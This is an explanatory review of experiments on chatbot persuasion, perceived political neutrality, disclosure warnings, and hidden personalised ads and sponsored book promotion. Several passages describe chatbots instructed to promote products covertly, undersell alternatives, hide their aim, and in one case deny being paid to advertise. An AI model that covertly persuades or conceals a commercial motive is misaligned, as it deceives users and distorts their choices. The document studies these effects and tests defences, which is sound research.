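Respondents also don't seem to have reasoned very logically about the direction of the supposed bias. A Republican who supports rent control might read that ChatGPT leans left, then hear it argue against rent control. A left-wing bias would be unlikely to produce an argument against a policy popular on the left, so the argument should be more credible, if anything. Yet the partisan messages also made ChatGPT less persuasive to people whose misconception went against their party's usual position. They may have treated ChatGPT as an opponent without working out which of its claims a bias would distort.

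If party loyalty were behind this, strong partisans should react more than weak ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between them, or between people who had trusted AI beforehand and people who hadn't. These comparisons involve smaller groups, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

### What people presumed about ChatGPT

After the conversation, respondents could describe ChatGPT as relatively neutral or as having a weak or strong bias to the left or right. The answers from the group that saw no message give some idea of what people assume without being told anything. Most of this group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against them, which fits the ratings of chatbots' answers in 2025.

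Both partisan messages made respondents in both parties more likely to think ChatGPT was biased against their own party, and the difference between the parties was no longer significant. One paragraph was evidently enough to change many people's assumptions about ChatGPT's politics.

Participants answered the question after ChatGPT had disagreed with them for three rounds, which may have made it look less neutral than they had assumed. The researchers also left out people who answered "don't know", who can't be counted as believing that ChatGPT is neutral. This group could be sizeable, since about a quarter of Americans in the Verasight poll were unsure whether generative AI is neutral.

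### Do chatbots persuade because they seem neutral?

In *LLMs can Correct Economic Falsehoods When Perceived as Neutral*, a conference abstract about a 500-person pilot, DiGiuseppe expected a larger survey to show that chatbots persuade "primarily due to their perceived political neutrality". The larger survey doesn't support "primarily", because respondents who read the strong message still moved 72% as far as those who read no message. The published paper claims only that perceived neutrality is one factor among several.

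Even 28% could be too low as a measure of how much neutrality matters, because many respondents may not have believed the message or may have forgotten it by the time they talked to ChatGPT. When asked at the end which bias the researchers had mentioned, between 20% and 24% got it wrong. The figure could also be too high, because the message may have done more than remove an impression of neutrality. Telling a Democrat that ChatGPT leans right presents it as an opponent, and people may resist an opponent more than they resist a source whose politics they have never thought about.

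The researchers could have told another group that independent tests had found ChatGPT neutral. If that group had changed their minds more than the group with no message, it would have been much better evidence that neutrality helps a chatbot persuade.

There is also evidence that a chatbot's arguments account for most of its persuasive effect. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o, which tried to talk them out of it. They described it to some people as an AI and to others as an "expert". Confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, and the description made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that the facts persuaded people, rather than an impression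 that AI is impartial. But people may well presume that an expert is impartial too, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when they lack that impression.

By contrast, Tormala and Lu found that people were more open to messages opposing their views if they believed an AI had written them, according to Stanford (2025). Participants considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person.

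### Labels that a machine wrote the text

If people presume that machines are impartial, labelling a text as AI-generated gives them no obvious reason to resist it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o supporting a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or left it unlabelled.

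The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Support rose by practically the same amount with the AI label as with no label, and the margin of error rules out the label having reduced the effect by more than about 18%. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. Without a label, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, so the label told many people something new. The word "expert" may have helped the labeled messages stay persuasive, since it praises the AI while identifying it.

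Labels are even less informative in a chat with a bot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. Since August 2026, EU law has required providers to make sure that chatbot users know they are dealing with an AI, which nearly all of these participants knew even without a label.

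Some studies do find that the source matters. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews experiments in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI. People can still be persuaded by an argument they rate poorly, but *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found a difference in beliefs too. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a chatbot, and their belief fell further if they thought they were talking to a human.

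### Naming an aim

Learning that a machine wrote a text doesn't tell a person whether the text might mislead them, or in which direction. DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan messages told people which way the chatbot was biased, which gave them a reason to doubt it. But a warning can work without naming a political side.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group the same AI label and the sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The group also saw the position the chatbot would argue for and its actual instructions, including one not to reveal its goal. The shift in opinion fell to 6.3 points, half the shift without a label. These participants silently argued against the chatbot more, but weren't noticeably angrier. All three groups had heard that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so the disclosure might reduce the chatbot's influence even more among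 ordinary users, who have no such hint.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) used a shorter and less specific warning. They told people that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, the warning cut belief change by 48%.

| What people learned | Study | Reduction in persuasion |
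|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message | Gallegos and colleagues | None found |
| They were talking to an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None found |
| No AI is perfectly neutral | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None found |
| The chatbot leaned towards the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23–28% |
| Chatbots can have instructions to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 48% |
| This chatbot had instructions to persuade, and for what | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About 50% |

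The studies differ in topics, chatbots and countries, so small differences between the rows mean little. Still, the messages that worked best described an aim or a tactic, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict. Those that named only the source, or admitted an unspecified imperfection, had no measurable effect. The general warning about ChatGPT also described no motive that people could suspect, and Orchinik and Rand's result makes it unlikely that the warning failed only because it named no party.

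### The cost of scepticism

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful and was trying to correct errors. Among people who strongly believed a misconception, the strong warning led about 12 in every 100 to keep a belief they would otherwise have given up. A few of the six beliefs are more debatable than the word "misconception" suggests. For example, whether the government should balance its budget like a household is partly a matter of values. Still, a warning that protects people from a dishonest chatbot can evidently make an honest one less useful.

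The strong message also slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots in general (d = −0.10) and made people less willing to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions (d = −0.20). Orchinik and Rand's warning didn't significantly reduce trust in generative AI.

In everyday use, users' reduced willingness to ask the chatbot could matter more than the arguing. The experiments assigned people a topic and paid them to discuss it, while ordinary users choose what to ask. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports that a chatbot instructed to slip in arguments about a universal basic income moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks, compared with 0.36 for a single conversation devoted to the subject. The stealthy chatbot never raised the subject with 40 percent of the people who used it. If corrections also depend on the topic coming up,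 a user who no longer asks ChatGPT about economics will see few of them.

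## Personalised ads woven into a chatbot's answers

In the political experiments, people resisted a chatbot's arguments more when they knew it had been instructed to persuade them. Websites usually disclose an advertiser's aim with a label such as "Sponsored". *Ads That Talk Back*, by Tang, Sun and colleagues, tested how people react to embedded ads with and without such a label. The Coursera recommendation comes from this experiment. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in December 2025.

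### How the chatbot chose and wrote its ads

The researchers built a website that worked much like ChatGPT's. When a participant sent a message, the system went through four steps:

1. A language model assigned the message to a topic from a fixed list, first a broad one and then a narrower one. A request for a nine-day itinerary in Seoul, for example, came under travel.
2. The model inferred a profile of the user from all the messages so far. The profile covered age, gender, location, occupation, ethnicity, interests and personality, and the instructions told the model to make assumptions that went beyond what the user had said.
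3. The system picked a product from its list for that topic, such as the booking site Expedia for travel. The model scored from 1 to 10 how closely the message related to the product.
4. The chatbot wrote its answer under hidden instructions that contained the profile, the product and a web address. It had to appeal to the user, mention the product "subtly and smoothly" and in a positive light when relevant, add the link whenever possible, and tailor the promotion to the profile.

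The system built up a profile of each user as they typed. One participant wanted a better job but was torn between two subjects, and the system recorded someone in their mid to late twenties who was ambitious and indecisive. When the participant mentioned studying IT and perhaps switching to finance, the profile changed to a male IT student. After the participant asked about working from home with as little human contact as possible, the profile also described the student as introverted. Another user's profile listed "Avoiding product promotions" as a likely interest, presumably because that person had complained about the ads.

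In slides on the earlier study of ads in search answers, Zelch (2024) shows a simpler way to insert ads. A model received a finished answer and had to add a mention of Samsung without using giveaway phrases, including "like" and "such as". Tang's system gave the chatbot the product before it started writing, so the product could shape the whole answer.

The ads varied a good deal. The chatbot might advise people who asked for a diet and exercise plan to track their calories with the app MyFitnessPal. In a teacher's cover letter, it wrote that the applicant makes classroom materials with the design tool Canva, a detail it had probably made up. When someone wanted a portfolio website, it put a placeholder link to LinkedIn in the code. A chatbot with no ads might easily include the same link, so even a suspicious user would have had no way to tell that it was promotion.

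### The six groups

The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot with no ads, with unlabelled ads or with labelled ads. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5, both of which are now old. The groups were small:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No ads | 29 | 28 |
| Unlabelled ads | 31 | 30 |
| Labelled ads | 28 | 30 |

These group sizes add up to 176, but Tang and colleagues report 179 participants. They presented the same group sizes and total at a conference after the journal version came out. A discrepancy of three people is too small to matter much, but the percentages are best treated as approximate.

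Each participant completed three assigned tasks, such as drafting a cover letter or planning a weekend away, and one they chose themselves. They then had three minutes to use the chatbot as they liked. A typical participant sent 20 messages in all.

The chatbot put an ad in every answer to which the product was even remotely relevant. Conversations contained an average of 7.9 ads, so about two in five answers had an ad if no answer had more than one. In the labelled version, each answer with an ad had a blue "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner. Clicking it opened a window that listed the advertised products, explained why the user was seeing them, and showed the profile.

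All the ads were based on user profiles, so the experiment can't show whether personalisation made them more effective or harder to notice.

### Noticing a brand and noticing an ad

In the four groups with ads, between 67% and 88% of participants said they had noticed products or brands. Fewer thought these mentions were advertising. After all, a chatbot without ads would also name LinkedIn if someone asked it for career advice.

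In the chat logs, about 18 participants, or 15% of those shown ads, asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop without being prompted by the researchers. One who had read the same recommendation several times asked whether it was a "spokesbot". Like other counts of unprompted remarks, this one underestimates how many people recognised the ads. The share was about a third in the study of search answers, but participants there were asked to judge texts and weren't trying to get a cover letter written.

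After raising the subject of advertising, the researchers asked participants whether they could tell if a chatbot had instructions to advertise to them. About 35% thought they could, 35% thought they couldn't, and 30% said it depended, for instance on whether they had asked for a recommendation. The answers differed little between the six groups (p = 0.71), so half an hour with a chatbot full of ads evidently didn't much change people's confidence that they could detect such instructions.

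Tang and colleagues report that only 51.7% of the participants who had the label noticed it. Because the sample was small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 39% to 64%. Very few participants clicked. The paper gives the number as four in one place and three in another, and the conference slides give it as two.

More people typed their objections into the chat, as in "remove the portion about nike, please". GPT-4o usually obliged, whereas GPT-3.5 had trouble leaving the ads out. Asking was not a safe way to find out about a commercial interest, however. One participant asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise, was told that it wasn't, and later complained that it had lied by saying something "technically true". (The ads were simulated, so indeed nobody had paid.)

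### "Popular and trustable"

According to the researchers, several participants noticed a brand and had an innocent explanation for it. One thought Coursera and LinkedIn were simply popular and trustworthy. Another called LinkedIn Learning "a trustable brand" that raised no concerns. A third compared the chatbot to a summary of search results and added that "search engines also highlight popular products".

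These participants noticed the product and took its presence as a sign of quality. This is the experiment's most direct evidence of what people assume about commercial neutrality.

The explanation is also quite reasonable, since a brand that comes up often in the training text will come up often in answers without anyone paying for it. But popular brands also buy advertising. One would expect a mention of Coursera whether the chatbot was neutral or Coursera had paid, so the brand's popularity does little to show which is true.

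Two of the researchers have since given advice that runs into this problem. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) suggest that readers consider whether a brand is widely known, because popular brands are probably ingrained in the model and obscure ones are more likely to be ads. This would have helped with Vital Choice, the less famous company that prompted the "spokesbot" question. But it would have led readers to trust mentions of Coursera, LinkedIn, Canva and Nike, all of which were ads in the researchers' own experiment. They also suggest looking for faint labels and sudden changes of tone. A change of tone is a better clue, at least while inserting ads still causes one.

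The links in the ads may have strengthened the presumption. They were part of the promotion, but some participants took them for references, and one said that the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources". Only seven participants clicked on any of the links. The regular chatbot users in the CNTI interviews also treated links as proof of accuracy.

A few people recognised the ads because they held a different presumption, that chatbots don't advertise at all. One found the ads "fairly obvious because most LLMs do not do that". Nearly all the participants had used ChatGPT, which had no ads when they took part. Ads will stand out less as more chatbots carry them, though OpenAI says the ads it has since introduced won't alter ChatGPT's answers.

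Nobody knows how common the belief in popularity was. The researchers sorted the open answers into 64 categories, which cover whether people noticed brands and how they felt about them, but not why they thought the brands were there. The people who gave a reason volunteered it, so others may have believed the same without saying so, or may have had no theory. A future experiment could easily ask, "Why do you think the chatbot mentioned Coursera?", which would be much less leading than asking whether they saw an ad.

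### Higher ratings for the chatbot with hidden ads

GPT-4o with unlabelled ads scored highest of any group for credibility, helpfulness, relevance and convincingness. Its users also liked the products more, with 15 of the 31 noticing them and feeling positive about them. With GPT-3.5, 10 of the 30 people who saw unlabelled ads felt negative about the products, and one participant described that model as "more of a salesperson". A more capable model seems to make a better advertiser, which is a reason to expect today's models to be harder to catch advertising than either of these.

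The two chatbots differed in more than the ads, so the comparison can't show whether people prefer answers with hidden ads. The chatbot without ads was instructed only to be a helpful assistant. The chatbot with ads also had a profile of the user, an instruction to appeal to that user, and links to include. People may have liked the personalisation and what looked like references, and merely tolerated the product mentions. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed another group whose chatbot had the profile and the instruction to appeal to the user, but no products to advertise.

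Tang and Shin find the ratings worrying because ads made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse on many tasks. They based that comparison mostly on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, which they ran on a smaller model (GPT-4o mini). On two of the six standard tests, the version with ads scored slightly higher. A chatbot can do slightly worse at mathematics and still write a good exercise plan, so participants weren't necessarily wrong to rate it well.

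Neutrality isn't among the scales on which the unlabelled GPT-4o group scored highest. The questionnaire asked whether the chatbot was fair, whether it was impartial and unbiased, and whether it was opinionated. The answers had a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of statements captures one thing, of 0.42, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. One possible reason is that people may well see something, such as a film review, as both fair and opinionated. The scale therefore can't show whether hidden ads made the chatbot seem less neutral.

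The label lowered GPT-4o's scores on every scale in the questionnaire. Only about half the people in the labelled groups noticed the label, so its effect on those who did was presumably larger. The researchers also say that it reduced trust, but the answers to their open question about trust don't support this. The differences between the six groups were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.64), as were those on whether the chatbot had influenced people's approach to the tasks (p = 0.27) or changed their minds (p = 0.63). The groups clearly differed in what they said about products and brands, as one would expect when only some of the chatbots promoted products.

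These findings don't rule out an influence from hidden ads, because an experiment with 30 people in each group will miss a medium-sized difference (d = 0.5) about half the time.

Participants sounded much harsher once the questions turned to advertising. One called chatbot ads "[EXTREMELY] manipulative", and others said they had felt angry and tricked after noticing the label. Some had surely changed their minds, but the word "manipulative" also echoed the questionnaire. Shortly before writing about the drawbacks of chatbot ads, participants had to rate the statement that the chatbot "was trying to manipulate me".

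About 58% of people who had seen no ads made mainly negative comments about chatbot advertising, compared with 71% of those who had seen ads. The 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points. Much of the criticism therefore seems to be a general opinion that people already held, or formed when asked, rather than a reaction to the ads in their own conversations.

### Would search ads give the same result?

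Researchers presented the experiment at a Federal Trade Commission conference in March 2026, where David Holtz of Columbia Business School commented on it. In *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, Holtz (2026) asked how far the findings are specific to chatbots, and whether a similar experiment with sponsored search results would turn out differently. The slides disclose that Holtz was also doing paid part-time work for OpenAI. The question is still a good one, because if people overlook ads everywhere, the experiment may have found nothing new about chatbots.

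Holtz also noted that the small sample makes the null results less convincing, and suggested analysing the two models together. Comparing all 61 people who saw unlabelled ads with all 58 who saw labelled ones would raise the chance of detecting a medium-sized difference from about 50% to nearly 80%.

Earlier research on news sites suggests that people commonly overlook ads. Native advertising, which is paid content that looks like the articles around it, is the closest older equivalent of an ad embedded in a chatbot's answer. Michelle Amazeen and Bartosz Wojdynski showed a labelled native ad on a news website to a representative sample of 800 Americans. Amazeen reports in an article for the watchdog Truth in Advertising that fewer than 10% recognised it as commercial.

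People do better with search engines. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, showed people a Google search in one of its surveys of media use. YouthLink Scotland's *AI is on the rise* reports that 51% could identify the top results as sponsored links. Over-65s did best, at 59%, compared with 37% of 16- to 24-year-olds.

| Where the ad was | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| News website (Amazeen and Wojdynski) | Recognising a labelled article as commercial | Under 10% |
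| Google search (Ofcom) | Identifying the top results as sponsored links | 51% |
| Chatbot (Tang and colleagues) | Reporting that one had noticed the "Sponsored" link | 52% |

The near-identical figures for search and the chatbot are a coincidence, because the tasks were so different. Ofcom's respondents answered a question about a page of results in front of them, while Tang's participants had the harder task of remembering a small link after half an hour of other work. But Ofcom's respondents had to connect the word "Sponsored" to particular results, and a person can notice the word without working out what it refers to.

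Holtz is probably right about the label, because people also miss ad labels in news and search, and nothing in Tang's results suggests that chatbot users are unusually careless. The belief in popular brands may not be unique to chatbots either. The participant who compared the chatbot to search results seems to have got the idea from search, and people who assume that the top Google result is the most relevant are thinking in a similar way.

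On a search page, the ad label marks particular results, so a user who notices it can scroll past them. Tang's label marked a whole answer. A user who noticed it under an exercise plan knew that something in the plan was promotion but had to click to learn what, and almost nobody clicked. Users also can't scroll past an ad that is written into a sentence of their own cover letter.

Only a direct comparison with search can show whether chatbots make ads harder to recognise, and Salvi and colleagues' book experiment is better suited to that because it includes a search page. Chatbots and search engines are also becoming less distinct. According to a conference abstract from the University of Georgia's Grady College, search engines have begun to embed sponsored content in the AI summaries above their results.

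### Which labels work

Wojdynski and his colleague Nathaniel Evans ran the best-known experiments on the wording and position of labels. In the first, people read a page with two stories, one of them a native ad. According to Brandknew's *Consumers Can't Tell Native Ads From Editorial Content*, the ad came in 12 versions with different labels. The marketing site Netimperative reports that readers were seven times more likely to identify the ad as paid content if it was labelled "advertising" or "sponsored content" than if it was labelled "brand voice" or "presented by".

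That is a large difference, but seven times a small share can still be small. In Amazeen's later experiment, fewer than 10% of participants recognised the ad as advertising, even though it was labelled. Part of the problem may be that some people misunderstand even the clearer words. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) cite several studies in which many people who saw the word "sponsored" did not understand that someone had paid for the content. A reader might think, for example, that a company had supported a journalist's work without influencing it.

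The label's position also made a big difference. Using eye tracking, Wojdynski and Evans found that 40% of readers looked at a label at the top of the page, 60% at one at the bottom, and 90% at one in the middle of the story. Labels in the middle or at the bottom led more people to recognise the ad, partly because more people looked at them (Wojdynski and Evans, 2016, abstract). The middle label was in an outlined box, which may partly explain its success.

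By these standards, Tang's label was decent but not the best available. It had one of the better words and the second-best position, and the 52% who noticed it are close to the 60% who looked at a label at the bottom of a news story. The researchers modelled it on Google's search ads and say they weren't trying to find the best design. A label in the middle of the answer, right beside the sponsored sentence, may work better. More people should notice it, and it would also show which recommendation someone had paid for, so a user who thinks Coursera is there because it is popular would learn otherwise as they read it. But findings about eye movements on a news page may not apply to a chat window, where people often skim a long answer for the part they need.

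Warning people in advance may also help. Amazeen and Muddiman, in *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?*, again found that labels on native ads often fail, but readers were more likely to recognise the ads after an "inoculation" message warning them about the practice. This fits the results of the political experiments that warned people about persuasive tactics.

It is less clear whether people will learn to recognise the ads by themselves. In the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*, Wojdynski wondered how recognition would change as the ads became less novel and readers more attuned to the labels. Ofcom's surveys, which cover online advertising more generally, have found no long-term improvement in adults' ability to spot it.

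Companies have a reason to avoid the most effective label. Wojdynski and Evans found that people who recognised an ad generally thought less of the brand and the publisher. In Amazeen and Muddiman's experiment, publishers lost credibility, and online publishers lost more than older ones with an established reputation. Participants rated GPT-4o lower when its ads had a label, even though half of them missed it, so chatbot makers could be hurt in the same way.

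## Shopping for a book with a chatbot told to promote some titles

The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues had about 400 people per group, compared with about 30 in Tang and colleagues' experiment. Its main result is also easier to interpret than a rating, because every participant had to choose one book.

The participants were Americans who read e-books at least one or two days a week. About three quarters of them also used an AI assistant at least a few times a week. They chose from 5,495 Kindle titles that the researchers took from lists of the decade's best books on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. The average price was $7.40, but participants expected to get their book free.

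When someone asked the chatbot for Second World War fiction, for example, a search tool found the five closest matches and the system picked one at random to be "sponsored". The search page listed ten books at a time, two of them sponsored. Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, they were on average as good and as relevant as the rest, so people unaffected by the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

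### Five versions of the shop

Each participant used one of five versions:

- Search: the page listed the sponsored books first, without a label.
- Chat placement: the chatbot showed five books on a row of cards, with the sponsored one first. Every book kept its description from the catalogue.
- Persuasion: the chatbot wrote its own description of each book, with hidden instructions to make the sponsored one much more attractive and never to reveal this.
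- Labelled persuasion: the chatbot also had to promote the sponsored books, but the researchers warned participants about this in advance and put a "Sponsored" label beside each of those books.
- Concealed persuasion: the hidden instructions also told the chatbot to be subtle and to make its descriptions about equally long, so that nobody would become suspicious.

The four chat versions ran on five models, assigned at random: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B. Companies have since released newer models, but these five were far more capable than the ones Tang and colleagues used.

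| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Sponsored share of the books they named | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Correcting the persuasion group's 61.2% for the 20% expected by chance, in the same way as for false alarms, gives:

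(61.2 − 20) / (100 − 20) ≈ 52%

So the chatbot persuaded about half of the people who would otherwise have chosen something else. By the same calculation, the labelled version persuaded 44% and the concealed version 26%.

These are large effects for a few minutes of shopping, but the instructions for the persuasion version were extreme ("Do not be afraid to be explicit"). A company that wanted to keep its customers would probably ask for something closer to the concealed version.

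### Who suspected anything

After choosing, participants answered yes or no to the question of whether they had noticed "any bias" in the recommendations. Those who said yes saw a list of all the books from their session and marked the ones that the system had seemed to favour. Detection accuracy is the share of those marked books that were sponsored, averaged over the whole group, and anyone who reported no bias counts as zero. For the persuasion group:

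0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179

The low score therefore comes mainly from the 78% who reported no bias. People who did report it were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured. (The score is not quite the share of people who identified the promoted books, because someone who marked one sponsored book and three others adds a quarter to the count.)

In the persuasion group, 61.2% chose a sponsored book and only 22.3% reported bias, so at least 38.9% of the group chose a sponsored book without reporting bias.

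If the chat placement group is used to correct for false alarms, about 13% of people noticed the blatant chatbot's persuasion and about 4% noticed the concealed chatbot's. The difference between the concealed chatbot and chat placement could easily be due to chance. The concealed chatbot still had half the effect of the blatant one.

Asking people whether they noticed "bias" probably missed some of what they noticed. Someone who asks for a recommendation expects the chatbot to prefer some books to others, and may take its enthusiasm for one of them as an honest opinion. The labelled group's answers strongly suggest this, since 60% said they had noticed no bias even though the researchers had told them that the chatbot would promote some books. Some may have forgotten the warning, but others may have thought that promotion isn't bias if the shop admits to it. Asking "Do you think anyone paid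 for these recommendations?" would have been a better test of whether people suspected a commercial motive.

Participants also had little reason to suspect the chatbot of promoting certain books, because they were getting a free book from a university study and nobody seemed to be selling anything. Customers of an online shop know that it makes money from sales, so they might be more suspicious of its chatbot.

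### Playing down the alternatives

The researchers had three AI models classify the persuasion techniques in the chatbots' book descriptions. The chatbots almost always praised the sponsored book and often described the others with reservations or little enthusiasm. They rarely made outright false claims. Playing down the alternatives was a better predictor of people choosing the sponsored book than praising it was.

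This doesn't show that praise is useless, because the chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, leaving hardly any conversations without praise to compare with. The chatbots also chose their techniques as each conversation developed, so a chatbot may have been more dismissive of the alternatives when the shopper already seemed to like the sponsored book.

If the finding is right, it helps explain why so few people noticed. A shopper who reads a dull description of a novel will probably conclude that the novel is dull, since they can't see the better description the chatbot could have written. Readers of a one-sided history of the Seattle strike are in much the same position. Underselling may also limit what a label can do, because "Sponsored" marks only the book the chatbot praised, not the four it undersold.

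### Chat compared with search

David Holtz asked whether Tang and colleagues' findings were specific to chatbots. The book experiment suggests that using a chatbot makes little difference when the sponsored book is simply listed first. Participants chose that book 4.4 percentage points more often with a chatbot than with a search page, but the gap could be due to chance, as the margin of error runs from about 1 point in favour of search to 10 points in favour of chat. The two groups were also about equally likely to report bias, so using a chatbot doesn't seem to make people less watchful.

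The most quoted comparison is between the persuasion group's 61.2% and the search group's 22.4%. The groups differed in more than the interface, because the chatbot tried hard to persuade people while the search page only changed the order of the books. The researchers attribute the effect to persuasion, not to the chat format.

The study had no search page with persuasive descriptions, so it is unknown how much the conversation added. The chatbot's descriptions appeared on cards beside the books, and the same text on a search page might have worked nearly as well. But the chatbot also wrote the descriptions of every competing book, which an advertiser can't do with an ordinary search ad.

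Participants rated their experience at 4.16 out of 5 with both the persuading chatbot and chat placement, and at 3.85 with the search page. Trying to steer people evidently didn't make the chatbot less pleasant to use. Tang and colleagues' participants also rated GPT-4o highly when it had hidden ads. A company that measured only satisfaction would not detect the problem.

Chatbots may affect what people buy even when promotion isn't the issue. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) found that people spent more when they shopped with conversational AI. Zac and Gal attribute this to subtle wording and more exposure to premium brands. According to ProMarket, these shoppers didn't get better products for the extra money. The book experiment couldn't have found such an effect, since participants weren't paying.

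### Do "Sponsored" labels work?

Salvi and colleagues predicted that the warning and labels would make people less likely to choose a sponsored book. The share who did so fell by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that such labels are far from sufficient. That conclusion is reasonable, because more than half of the labelled group still chose a sponsored book, but the experiment doesn't show that labels have no effect.

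The margin of error runs from a fall of about 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1. This range includes zero, but most of it is on the side of a useful reduction. The researchers adjusted their reported p-value of 0.47 for ten comparisons between groups, which makes the evidence for a reduction look weaker than it is. Without the adjustment, the p-value is 0.10. Adjusting is a sensible way to avoid announcing effects that don't exist, but it is less helpful to a reader who wants to know whether an effect is absent.

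The researchers chose a sample size that could detect a difference of about 10 points. If the true reduction is 5.7 points, an experiment this size will miss it about six times in ten. They would have needed nearly 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The effect can also be expressed as a share of the chatbot's influence, as with the political warnings. Persuasion raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 41.2 points above chance, so the labels and warning removed:

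5.7 / 41.2 ≈ 14%

The range is from a 31% reduction to a 3% increase, so the labels may have worked about as well as telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, which reduced persuasion by up to 28%. They almost certainly didn't work as well as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure of a chatbot's instructions, which halved persuasion.

The unlabelled persuasion group took part on 19–26 January 2026 and the labelled group on 9–11 February, so participants were not randomly assigned between the two. The researchers recruited both groups in the same way, so the people were probably similar, but a difference of a few points could come from who happened to sign up.

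The results for the five models are less consistent than the average suggests. These are the shares choosing a sponsored book:

| Model | Persuasion | Labelled persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.9% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.5% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% | 60.0% |

When people saw labels, they chose sponsored books less often with four of the models, by an average of 10 percentage points, but 12 points more often with GPT-5.2. Each figure comes from only about 80 people and could be off by 11 points, so the difference between models may be noise. It would be wrong to exclude GPT-5.2 just because it doesn't fit the pattern.

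GPT-5.2 may have been less inclined to deceive. In the unlabelled version, the researchers told the model to hide its aim and assured it that participants had consented to deception. In the labelled version, it had no need to hide its aim. If GPT-5.2 persuaded harder when it could do so openly, this would have masked some of the labels' effect. This is a guess, and the researchers found no sign that the models as a whole used different techniques in the two versions.

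### Why people chose labelled books anyway

The label in the book experiment was right beside the sponsored product, unlike Tang and colleagues' label, and the researchers had also explained beforehand what the chatbot would do. The label and explanation raised detection accuracy from 17.9% to 35.1%, but had much less effect on what people chose.

Some participants may not have seen the labels. The final survey had no question about them, and only about half of the participants in Tang and colleagues' study noticed its labels. But most people who read the instructions should have seen the advance warning.

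Others may have seen the sponsorship label, thought it irrelevant, and wanted the book anyway after reading its description. That choice would have been reasonable, since the sponsored books were no worse than the others. The chatbot also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to how the chatbot described the books. On a shopping site, "Sponsored" usually means a company paid for a better position. A shopper who understood it that way would know to ignore the order of the books but would have no reason to doubt the descriptions. "The chatbot wrote these descriptions to sell you this book" would be a more informative label, and closer to the disclosures that worked in the political experiments.

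Even telling people explicitly about a chatbot's bias doesn't always help. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others also read about the social harms of sycophancy. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot, but not its effect on how right they felt or whether they intended to repair the relationship. People may be especially reluctant to discount a chatbot that agrees with them.

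Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) report in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* that disclosure also failed to weaken a chatbot's influence on investment choices. Still, the effects of disclosure on chatbot ads have had comparatively little systematic evaluation, according to *LLMAdBench* (2026), a set of tests based on people's preferences about such ads.

### What people did after learning the truth

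At the end, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then debriefed them, told them which books had been sponsored, and let them choose again.

| Version | Kept the book before debriefing | Kept the book after | Switched to the dollar | Switched to the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% | 10 people | 5 people |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | 27.0% | 14 people | 1 person |
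| Persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | 26 people | 5 people |
| Labelled persuasion | 38.8% | 33.8% | 23 people | 3 people |
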